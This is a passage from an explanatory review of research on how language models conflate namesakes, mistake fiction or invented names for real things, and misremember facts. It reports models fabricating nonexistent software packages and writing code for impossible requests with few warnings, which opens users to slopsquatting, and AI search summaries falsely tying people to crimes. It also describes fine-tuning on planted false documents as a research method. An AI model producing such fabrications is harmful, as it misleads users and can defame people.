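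These scores also probably understate how often the models mixed people up. OpenAI models assigned the scores, and Chiang and Lee compared them with human ratings of 100 biographies from each of three models. The human raters ranked the models in the same order but gave lower scores, with 78.4 instead of 86.4 for Llama 2 13B and 92.1 instead of 96.3 for ChatGPT. They did not rate the 70B model. Because the automatic scores were off by as much as 8 points, a difference of 0.4 is weak evidence that one model did better than another.

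Fame had little influence on whom the models wrote about. When the passages included several people but the biography covered only one, that person had the most Wikipedia page views of the group in 45% to 55% of cases. Picking at random between two people would give 50%.

### Questions with several right answers

In *AmbigDocs* (2024), Lee, Ye and Choi tested the same skill with short questions. They generated 36,098 questions about shared names, covering places, works and organisations as well as people, and gave the models a passage about each entity. One question asks in which state Judge Day was born, and the passages describe three judges of that name. A program sorted the answers into five types:

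| Type | What an answer about Judge Day would look like |
|---|---|
| Complete | Gives each of the three judges' full names with the right state |
| Partial | Gives the full name and state of only one or two of them |
| Ambiguous | Gives one state, such as Ohio, without specifying which judge it means |
| Merged | Gives several states as the birthplace of a single "Judge Day" |
| No answer | The passages don't provide this information |

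Lee and colleagues consider merged answers the most problematic because they can mislead the reader. Llama 2 7B, for example, merged two US senators named Grundy into one who served from 1929 to 1930 and "again" from 1829 to 1838.

The table shows how often each model gave each type of answer when it received only relevant passages and no worked examples. Percentages are rounded.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Ambiguous | Merged | No answer |
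|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27% | 32% | 15% | 21% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 42% | 4% | 19% | 2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13% | 34% | 23% | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7% | 47% | 19% | 20% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 39% | 25% | 12% | 21% | 3% |

The share of complete answers ranged from 7% to 39%, while that of merged answers stayed between 19% and 23%. GPT-4 covered everyone with a given name far more often than GPT-3.5 did, but it merged people about as often.

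Llama 2 13B gave half as many complete answers as the 7B version. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models may favour particular passages or answers because they have memorised more. A simpler possibility is that the 13B model's shorter answers, which averaged 33 words compared with 54 for the 7B model, left less room to name everyone. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

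GPT-4 improved considerably when the prompt included two examples of complete answers. Its share of complete answers rose to 59%, and its share of merged answers fell to 13%. The other models' share of merged answers changed by less than two percentage points. GPT-4 could evidently separate many of the people it had merged, but didn't always do so without examples.

### Apple, Jaguar and Boeing

A model that receives no passages has to decide from memory what a name refers to. *To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 49 names that each belong to a company and also to an animal, a fruit, a mythological character, a person, a place or an abstract idea. All six models could describe both meanings when asked about each directly, so they had the knowledge.

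To find out which meaning a model used by default, the researchers asked it to group a list of names by what they had in common. All the models treated the animal names as animals and the surnames, such as Ford and Dell, as companies. The researchers then asked for a property meant to point to one meaning, such as Apple's founding year or colour. They counted an answer as right if it was about the intended thing, even if the year or colour was wrong.

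| Model | Preferred meaning | Other meaning | Other meaning, with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 87.8% | 63.3% | 69.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.6% | 63.3% | 87.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 77.6% | 75.5% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 85.7% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.8% | 75.5% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | 93.9% | 83.7% | 89.8% |

The hint named the type of thing, as in "the company Apple". Every model did worse on the meaning it didn't prefer without the hint, but for Mixtral and Llama 3 the difference was a single name.

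Most of these models come from different developers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. The closest comparison is between Mistral 7B and Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model from the same company with about 47 billion parameters. Without a hint, Mixtral got six more of the 49 names right in their less preferred meaning and did no better on the preferred one. With a hint, it did slightly worse than Mistral 7B on the less preferred meaning. A larger model may be better at setting aside the more common meaning, but a difference of six names between two models is weak evidence for this.

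Popularity explains some of the errors. When the researchers asked for Boeing's date of birth, none of the six models answered about the person, and Llama 3 gave the company's founding date. Wikipedia's article on the company had about 16 times as many views as the one on William E. Boeing. But when the question used his full name, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 both gave a birth date, 1 October 1881. For Tesla, the inventor's article had more views than the carmaker's, and five of the six models answered about the inventor.

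Some of the errors come from unclear questions. None of the six models gave the animal's speed when asked for the speed of "Jaguar", but all of them did when the question specified an animal. Jaguar's cars have speeds and Apple's products have colours, so an answer about the company can be reasonable. These mistakes are also easier to notice than a merged biography, because a user who asks for a birth date and gets a company's founding date can see what went wrong.

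Sedova and colleagues also asked each model to confirm its own answers. GPT-3.5 had given birth dates for six people and rejected all six. Mistral 7B rejected all ten of its dates, while Llama 3 70B rejected two of ten outright. When the researchers asked for an explanation, GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on 5 December 1901, then gave the same date as the correct one.

The wording of the check probably contributed, because the question was about "a person Disney" and the model was instructed to answer "No" if it couldn't answer. Still, a model that rejects dates it has just given can't be relied on to catch its own mix-ups.

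### Separating namesakes in GPT-5.1's memory

In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) built GPTKB 2.0, a database of facts that GPT-5.1 generated from parametric memory. (Yujia Hu, the lead author, is not the Hu whose team tested models on pairs of similar scientists.) Earlier databases of model-generated facts mostly identified entities by name alone, so they could merge the city of Munich with the 2005 film *Munich*.

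GPTKB 2.0 keeps them apart by giving each entity an identifier and a short description. The process starts with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and repeats four steps:

1. GPT-5.1 receives an entity's name and description and lists facts about it, each with a subject, a relation and an object.
2. GPT-5-mini decides whether each object is a named entity or something else, such as a date.
3. A program finds the five most similar names already in the database. GPT-5-mini then uses the new fact to decide whether any of them is the same entity. If the fact is that "Munich" is a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric, it can't mean the city.
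4. If nothing matches, GPT-5.1 writes a description of the entity, and GPT-5-mini uses it to check again among entries with exactly the same name. An entity that still has no match gets its own entry and goes back to step 1.

The finished database has 38.4 million facts about 1.6 million entities. Of these entities, 131,990 share a name with at least one other, including 309 called "Faculty of Law". The researchers checked 100 examples of each kind of decision by hand:

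| Decision | Errors |
|---|---|
| Merging a mention with an existing entity of the same name | 2% |
| Merging a mention with an existing entity of a different name | 9% |
| Keeping two entities with the same name separate | 0% |
| Creating an entity that has no duplicate under a similar name | 5% |

One of the two errors in the first row involved two women named Eleonora Gonzaga. The system merged the mother of Guidobaldo II della Rovere, a duke of Urbino, with a Holy Roman Empress who lived a century later.

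The 2% false-merge rate covers all the names in the sample, including those that probably refer to just one thing. Only a shared name can cause this error, so the rate among shared names must be at least as high and could be much higher. The sample is also small, and two errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

The system also gives the models more help than they get in ordinary use. When the researchers removed the second check, which relies on descriptions, the system merged 5 of 100 new entities with existing ones. Someone who types only a name into a chatbot gives it no description or related fact. GPTKB 2.0 is good evidence that recent models can keep namesakes apart when they have context, but it doesn't measure how often they do so without it.

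Hu and colleagues also compared three OpenAI models before choosing which to use. They gave each one 50 mentions that needed a new entry and 50 that matched an existing one. GPT-5-nano got 10 of the 50 new entities wrong, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 got one wrong each. OpenAI hasn't published the models' sizes, but nano is presumably the smallest. If so, the gain from greater size came between nano and mini. The test was too easy to show any further gain with GPT-5.1.

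On recalling facts, the three models differed in another way:

| Model | Typical number of facts per entity | Share rated true |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 8 | 86.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 33 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 47 | 83.5% |

Multiplying the two columns suggests that nano gave about one fact per entity that the researchers did not rate true, compared with about ten for mini and eight for GPT-5.1. The smallest model made the fewest errors because it gave the fewest facts. The researchers did not report how many of the errors were facts about a namesake, so we can't tell from these figures whether conflation follows the same pattern.

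Bojie Li's much larger comparison of model sizes can't show this either, because he removed most questions that could involve namesakes. Sakata and colleagues mainly measured how models represent namesakes, rather than the text models generate about them.

### Two lawsuits over search summaries

Mistakes about people can do serious harm. In July 2023, Jeffery Battle, a US Air Force veteran and businessman known as "The Aerospace Professor", sued Microsoft over a summary at the top of Bing's search results. According to the complaint, quoted in the law firm BCLP's article *AI & Your Business* (2024), the summary began with Battle's name and nickname, then continued with "However" and the eighteen-year prison sentence of a different man, Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft* identifies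 Jeffrey Leon Battle as a member of the "Portland Seven", a group who tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Search results are the likely source of this mix-up. According to the complaint, Bing labeled the summary as AI-generated from several online sources, and the summary linked to the other man's Wikipedia page. Eugene Volokh, a law professor quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT-Powered Bing Sued for Libel Over Its AI-Induced Hallucinations*, knew of no other website that connected the two men. If none did, Bing's system made the mistake itself by combining separate pages, much as Llama 2 did with the two Dick Hanleys. Parametric memory could have contributed, but the events described in the complaint can be explained without it.

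BCLP calls this type of claim "libel by juxtaposition", meaning that a text puts true information about two people together so that it seems to describe one person. That idea has not been tested in open court in this case. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland granted Microsoft's request to send the dispute to arbitration. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* puts Battle's claim at $25 million and says the court's docket did not show whether the arbitration had finished.

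In the second case, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google in February 2026 over an AI Overview, the generated summary that often appears above its search results. He claimed that the summary falsely described him as a convicted sex offender, The Canadian Press reported in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026). The summary allegedly listed convictions for sexual assault, internet luring involving a child and assault causing bodily harm, and described him as being on the national sex offender registry. He sought $1.5 million, Powless reported in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026), but a notice filed on 29 July ended the suit.

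The cause is less clear here than in Battle's case. Google's AI Overviews draw on search results, so the system may have taken the convictions from a page about someone else, or the model may have invented them. The allegations are consistent with both explanations, and the suit has ended, so no trial will settle the question. Neither lawsuit is evidence about model size, because each involves a single search product, with no comparison to a smaller or larger model given the same pages.

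## Fictional, invented and real things

Language models can confuse fictional or invented things with real ones in three ways. A model can classify a fictional entity as real, for example by including Hogwarts in a list of British boarding schools. It can correctly identify a story as fiction but still use its details in an answer about the real world. For example, an answer about the historical King Duncan might describe Macbeth murdering him in his bed, which happens to the character of the same name in Shakespeare's play. A model can also treat a name that someone has just made up as the name of something real. Fairly small models already avoid the first mistake when asked directly, but the third is still common in some of the largest open models.

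### Asking whether something is real

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, asked Qwen3-8B questions such as "Is Princess Peach real or fictional?" They began the answer for it with "It is" and read the probabilities it gave to the next word. The model's belief that an entity e is real is then:

p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

They averaged this over three wordings of the question and three system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation). The separation score is the average p(e) for real entities minus the average for unreal ones, so 1 means perfect separation and 0 means the model doesn't distinguish between them.

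Each fictional or invented entity was paired with a real one of the same type, such as Princess Peach with Princess Diana, or an invented mineral called orrenite with olivine. Separation was 0.992 for the 24 pairs involving famous fiction and 0.938 for the 24 pairs involving invented names. The second score is lower mainly because the model gave some real things too low a probability of being real. The average probability was 0.8% for the invented entities, but only 94.6% for their real partners, which included the English town of Ravenglass.

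The test adapts one from *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* by Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), who used larger models and 146 entities: 50 real, 49 from famous fiction and 47 made up. They used seven wordings, some with two-word answers such as "made up". Longer answers have lower probabilities, so they took the nth root of the probability of an answer with n tokens before applying the formula. The table gives the separation scores from both studies, multiplied by 100. The first row is from Sutradhar and Roger.

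| Model | Real vs famous fiction | Real vs made-up names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.2 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.8 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.5 | 78.0 |

The 8B model's scores aren't comparable with the others because its test used different entities and wordings. The other two models were given the same test, and the 70B model did slightly better on famous fiction but 9 points worse on made-up names. These two models come from different companies, so the differences may not be due to size.

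The 70B model's score on made-up names is also too high. Nutter and colleagues removed five of their 156 candidates because Llama misclassified them, including four made-up names that it rated more likely real than not. Qwen had classified all five correctly. Putting the four names back would lower Llama's score by roughly 2 to 7 points, depending on how likely it rated them to be real. Removing them made sense because the study measured how later training damages a distinction that a model could already make, but the scores therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model without that training calls an invented thing real.

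The researchers chose the wordings in a similar way, keeping seven of 15. They rejected one that asked whether an entity was "a character or thing from fiction, or from the real world", which separated real from unreal entities by only about 5 points. The scores therefore show what these models can do with wordings that work well for them.

The formula also uses only the probabilities of the two answers it compares. If a model gives "real" a probability of 3% and "fictional" 1%, the formula puts its belief that the entity is real at 75%, even though the model would almost certainly have written something else. For most of the wordings, the two answers together typically had a probability below 5%. Nutter and colleagues therefore also let the models write replies and had another model judge them. Among replies that took a position, Qwen called made-up entities real in 1% to 4% of cases across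 three runs, and Llama did so in 6% to 11%. Both called famous fictional entities real in 2% of cases or fewer.

Training can change these results far more than the choice of model did. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers train a model on articles and reports that present a false claim as true. Nutter and colleagues did this with documents about an invented company, Nexus Research, and its AI system. Qwen3-14B then also treated fictional things unrelated to the documents as real. Its measured belief in the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3% to 53%, and its belief in Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%. Separation between real and made-up entities fell from 87.4 to 31.4 for Qwen and from 78.0 to 22.6 for Llama, so five times as many parameters gave no obvious protection.

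Training on a single false fact can make a model more likely to believe that invented entities are real. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on documents about one false fact. On average, belief in invented entities rose from 0.8% to 34%, while belief in famous fictional ones rose from 0.2% to 6%. This may be because the model's earlier training data included a lot of text that identifies Hogwarts as fictional, but nothing about invented names such as orrenite.

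### When a story supplies the answer

A model that correctly calls *Macbeth* a play can still present the play's version of Duncan's death as history, so asking it whether *Macbeth* is real or fictional won't catch this mistake. The best-known evidence comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. A few of the questions concern fiction. When asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave the Three Laws of Robotics, which Isaac Asimov made up for the robots in his stories.

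Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false statements that are probable given the training text. They expected these to become more common with size, because a larger model learns its training text better and may repeat the superstitions in it more reliably. A larger model should make fewer errors that come from not having learned enough, such as GPT-3's answer of 14,812 when it multiplied 1,241 by 123.

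The results matched this prediction. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller, and the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families showed the same general trend. The largest GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, and was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models did better on control questions that had the same sentence structure but no misconception behind them, so the form of the questions doesn't explain the decline.

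Part of the decline comes from the researchers counting any answer without a false claim as truthful, even a useless one. The smallest GPT-3 responded to a question about what happens if you smash a mirror by saying that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, which is true but doesn't answer the question, while the largest responded that you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models gave more informative answers, so they had more chances to be wrong. However, they also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where a model can't score well by avoiding the question.

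The researchers' choice of questions also lowered the largest GPT-3's score. They selected 437 of the 817 questions by testing candidates on that model and dropping those it consistently answered correctly. As *Scaling Language Models* (2021) points out, this selection can't explain the trend in the other model families. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a later collection of tasks on which larger models do worse, also attributes the result to imitation of the training text.

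The trend reversed in larger and newer models. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) compared neighbouring sizes within 14 model families and divided the change in TruthfulQA score by the change in score on a reasoning test. If the next size up gains 5 points in reasoning and loses 1 in truthfulness, the ratio is −0.2. The ratio was negative among small models and positive among large ones, but the size at which it changed sign varied widely:

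| Family | Parameters at the change of sign |
|---|---|
| OPT | 0.12 billion |
| Cerebras, GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion |
| BLOOM | 1.7 billion |
| Pythia | 3.5 billion (95% interval 2.9 to 13.4) |
| Falcon | 7 billion |

This can be consistent with the 2021 results for GPT-Neo/J. If truthfulness falls up to 1.3 billion parameters and then partly recovers, a 6-billion-parameter model can still score below the smallest one. In the Phi and Gemma families, whose developers selected the training text more carefully, the ratio was positive at every size tested. The original decline therefore occurred only with certain training data and model sizes, and most models now in use are well beyond the range where it occurred. Recent models may have improved partly because the test's questions and answers have been online since 2021.

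TruthfulQA covers 38 subjects, so a higher total score doesn't show that a model repeats fewer fictional details as fact. Two later studies are more directly about fiction. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested whether fictional statements in a prompt make a model less likely to label true statements as true. They asked 21 open models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither, then asked again with 100 other statements before the question. Some of these were from fiction, such as one placing the city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, and others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

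The retraction rate is the share of true statements that a model accepted the first time but not the second. For statements about cities, the median rate was 27% after the fictional statements (17% when these included only statements that are true within their stories) and 51% to 53% after the invented ones. The pattern was similar for definitions of words, with 29% to 34% for fiction and 49% to 67% for invented words. The statements that models tended to retract included some with ambiguous names, such as Lima, which is both the capital of Peru and a city in Ohio.

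A model that stops agreeing that Surat is in India has retracted a fact, but it hasn't moved Surat to a fictional country, so the retraction isn't a leak. The 100 strange statements may have signalled to the models that the usual standard of truth no longer applied. Still, the experiment shows that familiar fiction disturbs true beliefs less than invented material does, which fits the pattern in Sutradhar and Roger's fine-tuned models.

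Dies and colleagues also trained probes to separate true statements from all others using the models' internal representations. They then retrained the probes with the fictional or invented statements relabelled as true. Fewer than 2% of the true statements about cities, and fewer than 8% of the true definitions, lost their "true" label. The models seem to represent true statements distinctly enough that adding fiction to the same category barely moves the boundary. These figures are medians across all 21 models, so they don't show whether model size affects the result.

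The second study, *FictionalQA* (2025), trained models of several sizes on fictional documents. The models got better at predicting answers to questions about those documents, but not to real trivia questions, on which some stronger models got slightly worse. This suggests that training on fiction does little general damage to factual knowledge, but the study didn't test the Duncan problem, which arises when a story and a history book describe the same person differently.

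The work on overshadowing is still the best guide to Duncan's case, because far more text describes Shakespeare's version of his death than the historical one. The studies of fiction don't show how often a larger model would give the historical account.

### Requests for things that don't exist

Most people who come across an invented name assume it is real and ask a model for help. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested this situation with 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil and 91 similar ones that could be solved. It gave them to 17 open models with between 6.7 and 671 billion parameters.

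Some of the requests were impossible in theory, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with fixed memory. Others relied on a plausible package, file or feature that doesn't exist, such as "express-fastrouter", supposedly an add-on for the web framework Express. A third group included misspelled names of real packages and familiar problems with an unusual twist.

Dasu and colleagues counted a response as a hallucination if it relied on something that doesn't exist or can't be true. To separate hallucinations from ordinary bugs, they asked whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it relied on. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. The rates below are shares of all responses to the impossible requests, including those where the model gave a warning but wrote the code anyway.

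| Model size | Impossible in theory | Plausible but nonexistent | Nonexistent npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7B (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14B to 32B (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80B and above (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The last column is part of the one before it. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers download from public registries, and npm is the main registry for JavaScript.

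Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities but only somewhat better at recognising plausible things that don't exist. On the plausible requests, the hallucination rate fell from 71% in the middle group to 61% in the large group, but that drop depends on one model, MiniMax-M3 (428 billion parameters), which hallucinated on 31% of them. The other four large models average about 69%, and about 94% on npm and Rust packages, which is slightly worse than the middle group. MiniMax-M3 also used up its entire output limit on 28 of the 361 requests without giving an answer. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.2, hallucinated on all 22 requests for nonexistent npm and Rust packages.

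The study's cleanest comparison is between two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, with 21 and 117 billion parameters. Both hallucinated on 46% of the impossible requests overall. The larger one hallucinated slightly less often on theory (26% versus 30%) and about as often on plausible names (80% versus 79%). However, both are mixture-of-experts models, and the gap between them is much smaller in the parameters they use for each token (5.1 billion for the larger one and 3.6 billion for the smaller).

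The researchers rounded the weights of every model up to 32 billion parameters to 4 bits, but ran the larger models at full precision. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such rounding reduces how much a model can store, so some of the larger models' advantage may come from precision rather than size.

The difference between theory and names makes sense given what models can learn from text. The impossibility of certain algorithms appears repeatedly in textbooks, so a model can memorise it like any other common fact. Hardly anyone writes that a package called "express-fastrouter" doesn't exist. To identify the name as invented, a model would need to have memorised the names of nearly all real packages, including the obscure ones that even large models remember poorly, and to treat a name's absence from them as evidence that the package doesn't exist.

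The form of a name also matters. Models caught misspelled names of real packages 86% of the time, usually by correcting them, but accepted correctly spelled names of nonexistent npm packages 94% of the time. A misspelling resembles one familiar name and looks wrong, while "express-fastrouter" combines familiar parts in the usual way. This difference in form may partly explain why models did so much better in the "real or fictional?" tests. Names such as "Xelytic Reasoner" look invented, and the question itself suggested that they might be.

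The phrasing of the request also affected how often models hallucinated. They did so on 64% of requests for an example to include in internal documentation, but on 43% of requests from someone learning the language. Dasu and colleagues conclude that models comply more readily when a request sounds like routine work. This is consistent with the internal evidence that a model can represent a name as unfamiliar and still answer.

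### Warnings that come with the code

About 66% of the hallucinated responses presented complete code with no caveat. Another 19% included a caveat that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, but still provided the code. Another 13% solved a different problem with no clear warning to the user.

Stronger models hedged more. The two oldest, CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B, gave a warning in 4% of their hallucinations, while the three models with the lowest hallucination rates did so in 29%. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models learn to notice a problem before they learn to refuse. The evidence for this is tentative, because the correlation across all 17 models was weak (−0.46, p = 0.06) and the judge agreed with human labels on the type of behaviour only 67% of the time. The stronger models also weren't always larger, as Gemma 4 31B, one of those three, has far fewer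 parameters than several models that did worse.

The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests. This shows that they could have been much more careful and still been helpful, so helpfulness doesn't justify their low refusal rates.

### Is it a conflation or a fabrication?

One request was for help using the npm package "dotenv-vault-lite" to load environment variables, the settings that a program reads when it starts. The package doesn't exist, but 16 of the 17 models treated it as real. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, sample code, a list of options and a security tip.

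The claim that the package exists and can be installed is a fabrication, though the user supplied the name. The instructions are harder to classify. A real and very popular package called dotenv does the same job, and it has a function called "config" with the options "path", "encoding" and "debug". DeepSeek's sample code uses that function and those options, and it loads the nonexistent package into a variable called "dotenv". These details are true of a related entity, so they look like conflation.

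The task may have caused this, rather than the name. A request to load environment variables in JavaScript suggests dotenv whatever the package is called, so the model could have written its usual code and changed the package name. Repeating the task with a name unlike any real package's, such as "brellin", would help test this. If the model still wrote the same function and options, the task would be enough to explain them; otherwise, the resemblance between the names would be the more likely cause.

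Other responses are easier to classify. When asked about "@secure-io/sanitize", a package that doesn't exist, MiniMax-M3 called it a lightweight package from Microsoft and documented its options. This is fabrication unless those details match some other package. The false link to Microsoft also gives the user a reason not to check.

The distinction matters less to someone who runs the installation command. Attackers can register names that models accept or invent and fill the packages with malicious code, a practice known as slopsquatting. Checking names against a registry would catch many of these errors, but not all. In 18% of the hallucinations about plausible but nonexistent things, the model had attached the fictional name to ordinary code that used real packages, so the code would run.

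A registry check can also pass a wrong recommendation because a package with the same name exists. MiniMax-M2.7 recommended a Python package called "pywfm" for reading files from an oscilloscope. The real pywfm is a tool from 2015 for an unrelated machine-learning method. The model may have invented a name that was already in use, or recalled a real name and attached the wrong purpose to it, and its answer would look the same either way.

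## Right entity, wrong fact

A language model asked where Oasis played their first gig may describe the Manchester band correctly but name the Haçienda, the city's most famous nightclub at the time. The right answer is the Boardwalk, another Manchester club. This is a relational error because the model identified the right band but gave a wrong fact about it.

In the recall process that Geva and colleagues traced, this could happen in at least two ways. The early layers may add "Manchester" and "Gallagher" to the band's name but no venue, so the model outputs a likely one. Or they may add the Boardwalk along with many other associations, and the later layers extract something more strongly linked to Manchester music.

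### Recognising the subject and getting the details right

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured these two abilities separately in 25 models. Its program picks an entity at random from Wikidata and prompts the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular details. For Oasis, these might be the band's record label, genre and place of formation. To prevent confusion with namesakes, the prompt also gives a person's years of birth and death, or the type of thing the entity is.

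The program sets aside abstentions and compares each remaining response with the entity's Wikipedia description. If the two are too different, it counts the response as a failure to recognise the entity. If they are similar enough, it checks the three details. This gives two rates:

recognition failures = responses that fail the first check ÷ responses that are not abstentions

detail errors = wrong details ÷ details requested in responses that pass the first check

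| Rate | Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters | Large proprietary models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition failures | 54.75% | 11.91% |
| Detail errors | about 51.5% | about 27% |

Robertson and colleagues report that detail errors fell by "approximately 24.59%", but their results for individual models show that the drop is in percentage points. Detail errors therefore fell by almost half, while recognition failures fell by nearly four-fifths.

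Among responses that passed the first check, the share with two or three wrong details fell from 53% for the small models to 19% for the large ones, but the share with exactly one rose from about 34% to 40%. By a rough estimate from these figures and the recognition rates, for every 100 questions attempted, the small models gave about 39 responses that were about the right entity but had at least one wrong detail, and the large models gave about 52. The large models gave far fewer flawed responses in total (64 instead of 94), but more of this kind, because the small models often failed the first check.

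Some of these errors are omissions, because the program counts a detail as wrong if the response leaves it out. An accurate overview of Oasis that never mentions a record label therefore has one "error". The first check also agreed with human judgment only 79% of the time, compared with 88% for the second.

The comparison may understate how much the large models improved on details. The program checks details only for entities that a model recognises, and large models recognise more of the obscure ones, whose details are harder to get right. The difference could be larger on the entities that both groups recognised.

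The proprietary models' sizes are unknown, but three Llama models give a comparison within one family:

| Model | Recognition failures | Detail errors | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 52% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27% | 31% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 27% | 38% |

Recognition failures fell by more than half from 70 to 405 billion parameters, while detail errors fell by only about four points. The 405B model often abstained, probably on many questions it would have got wrong, which may explain some of the gain in recognition. Size is far from the only influence. Qwen2.5 72B is about as large as the middle Llama model but had recognition failures of 55% and detail errors of 48%.

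### Stored but not recalled

When a model gets a detail wrong, it may lack the fact, or it may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) designed a test to distinguish the two cases. They asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, collecting eight answers per question with and without "thinking", the intermediate text that a model can write before its final answer.

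The test for encoding gives the model the Wikipedia text that comes before the fact. For Oasis, this would be a passage about the band's early days that stops just before the words "the Boardwalk". In one task the model continues the passage, and in the other it answers a question about the passage. The passage resembles what the model saw in training, so it should help the model produce the fact if anything can.

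To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four short questions. Two are direct, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?", and two are reverse, such as "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk?" Each question gets a grade:

g = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A fact counts as encoded if g without thinking is above 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tasks. It counts as known only if g is above 0.5 on all four short questions. A fact that is encoded but not known, even with thinking, is a recall failure.

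The table shows the four sizes of Gemma 3 and two of the strongest models. The last column is the facts recalled directly (without thinking) divided by the facts encoded.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Recall failure | Direct recall ÷ encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 24% |
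| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 32.8% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 74% |

Encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to about 32%. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but, without thinking, failed to recall 26% to 34% of them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scale increases what a model stores but doesn't necessarily improve what it can access.

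### Does scale improve storage but not access?

The last column of the table shows the opposite trend. A model can only have a recall failure on a fact that it has encoded, and the 27B Gemma encoded more than five times as many facts as the 1B version. The share of encoded facts that the models recalled directly rose from 6% to 47%, but that was not enough to offset the growth in encoded facts, so recall failures still increased.

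Part of that rise could come from the test. A small model may sometimes complete a passage by guessing from its content. The test would then count the fact as encoded even though the model never stored it, which would make the model's recall look worse. Calderon and colleagues tried to select facts that a reader couldn't guess from the passage, but they could not inspect what each model had stored.

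The standard for knowing a fact is also strict. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of its encoded facts, but met the full standard for only 65%. So for about half of the encoded facts it didn't "know", it failed only the reverse questions. Someone asking a direct question, such as where Oasis first played, would run into a recall failure at about half the headline rate.

The larger Gemma models were also trained on more text, which may explain some of the extra storage. Gemma provides the study's only evidence on the effect of parameter count, because none of the other families has published sizes.

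The near-complete encoding in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro applies to facts from Wikipedia, which developers almost certainly include in their training text. It may not extend to more obscure facts, such as the hardest ones in Bojie Li's benchmark. For those, storage limits and how often a fact appears in the training text probably still matter a great deal.

Popularity affected recall more than it affected encoding, even for facts from Wikipedia. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. So, at least in the strongest models, many of the errors that earlier studies attributed to missing knowledge of rare entities may be failures to recall encoded facts. In the smaller Gemma models, the gap in encoding between popular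 and unpopular pages was much larger.

A recall failure isn't always a relational error, because the passage helps the model identify the entity as well as recall the fact. For example, one band in the benchmark is called Love and Money, a name that could mean many things without context. A model that fails on a short question about such a band may have trouble with the name rather than the fact. The study graded answers as right or wrong but did not sort the wrong ones by which entity's facts they contained.

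### The reversal curse

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns "A is B" may be unable to answer a question that starts from B. For example, a model can correctly say that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there.

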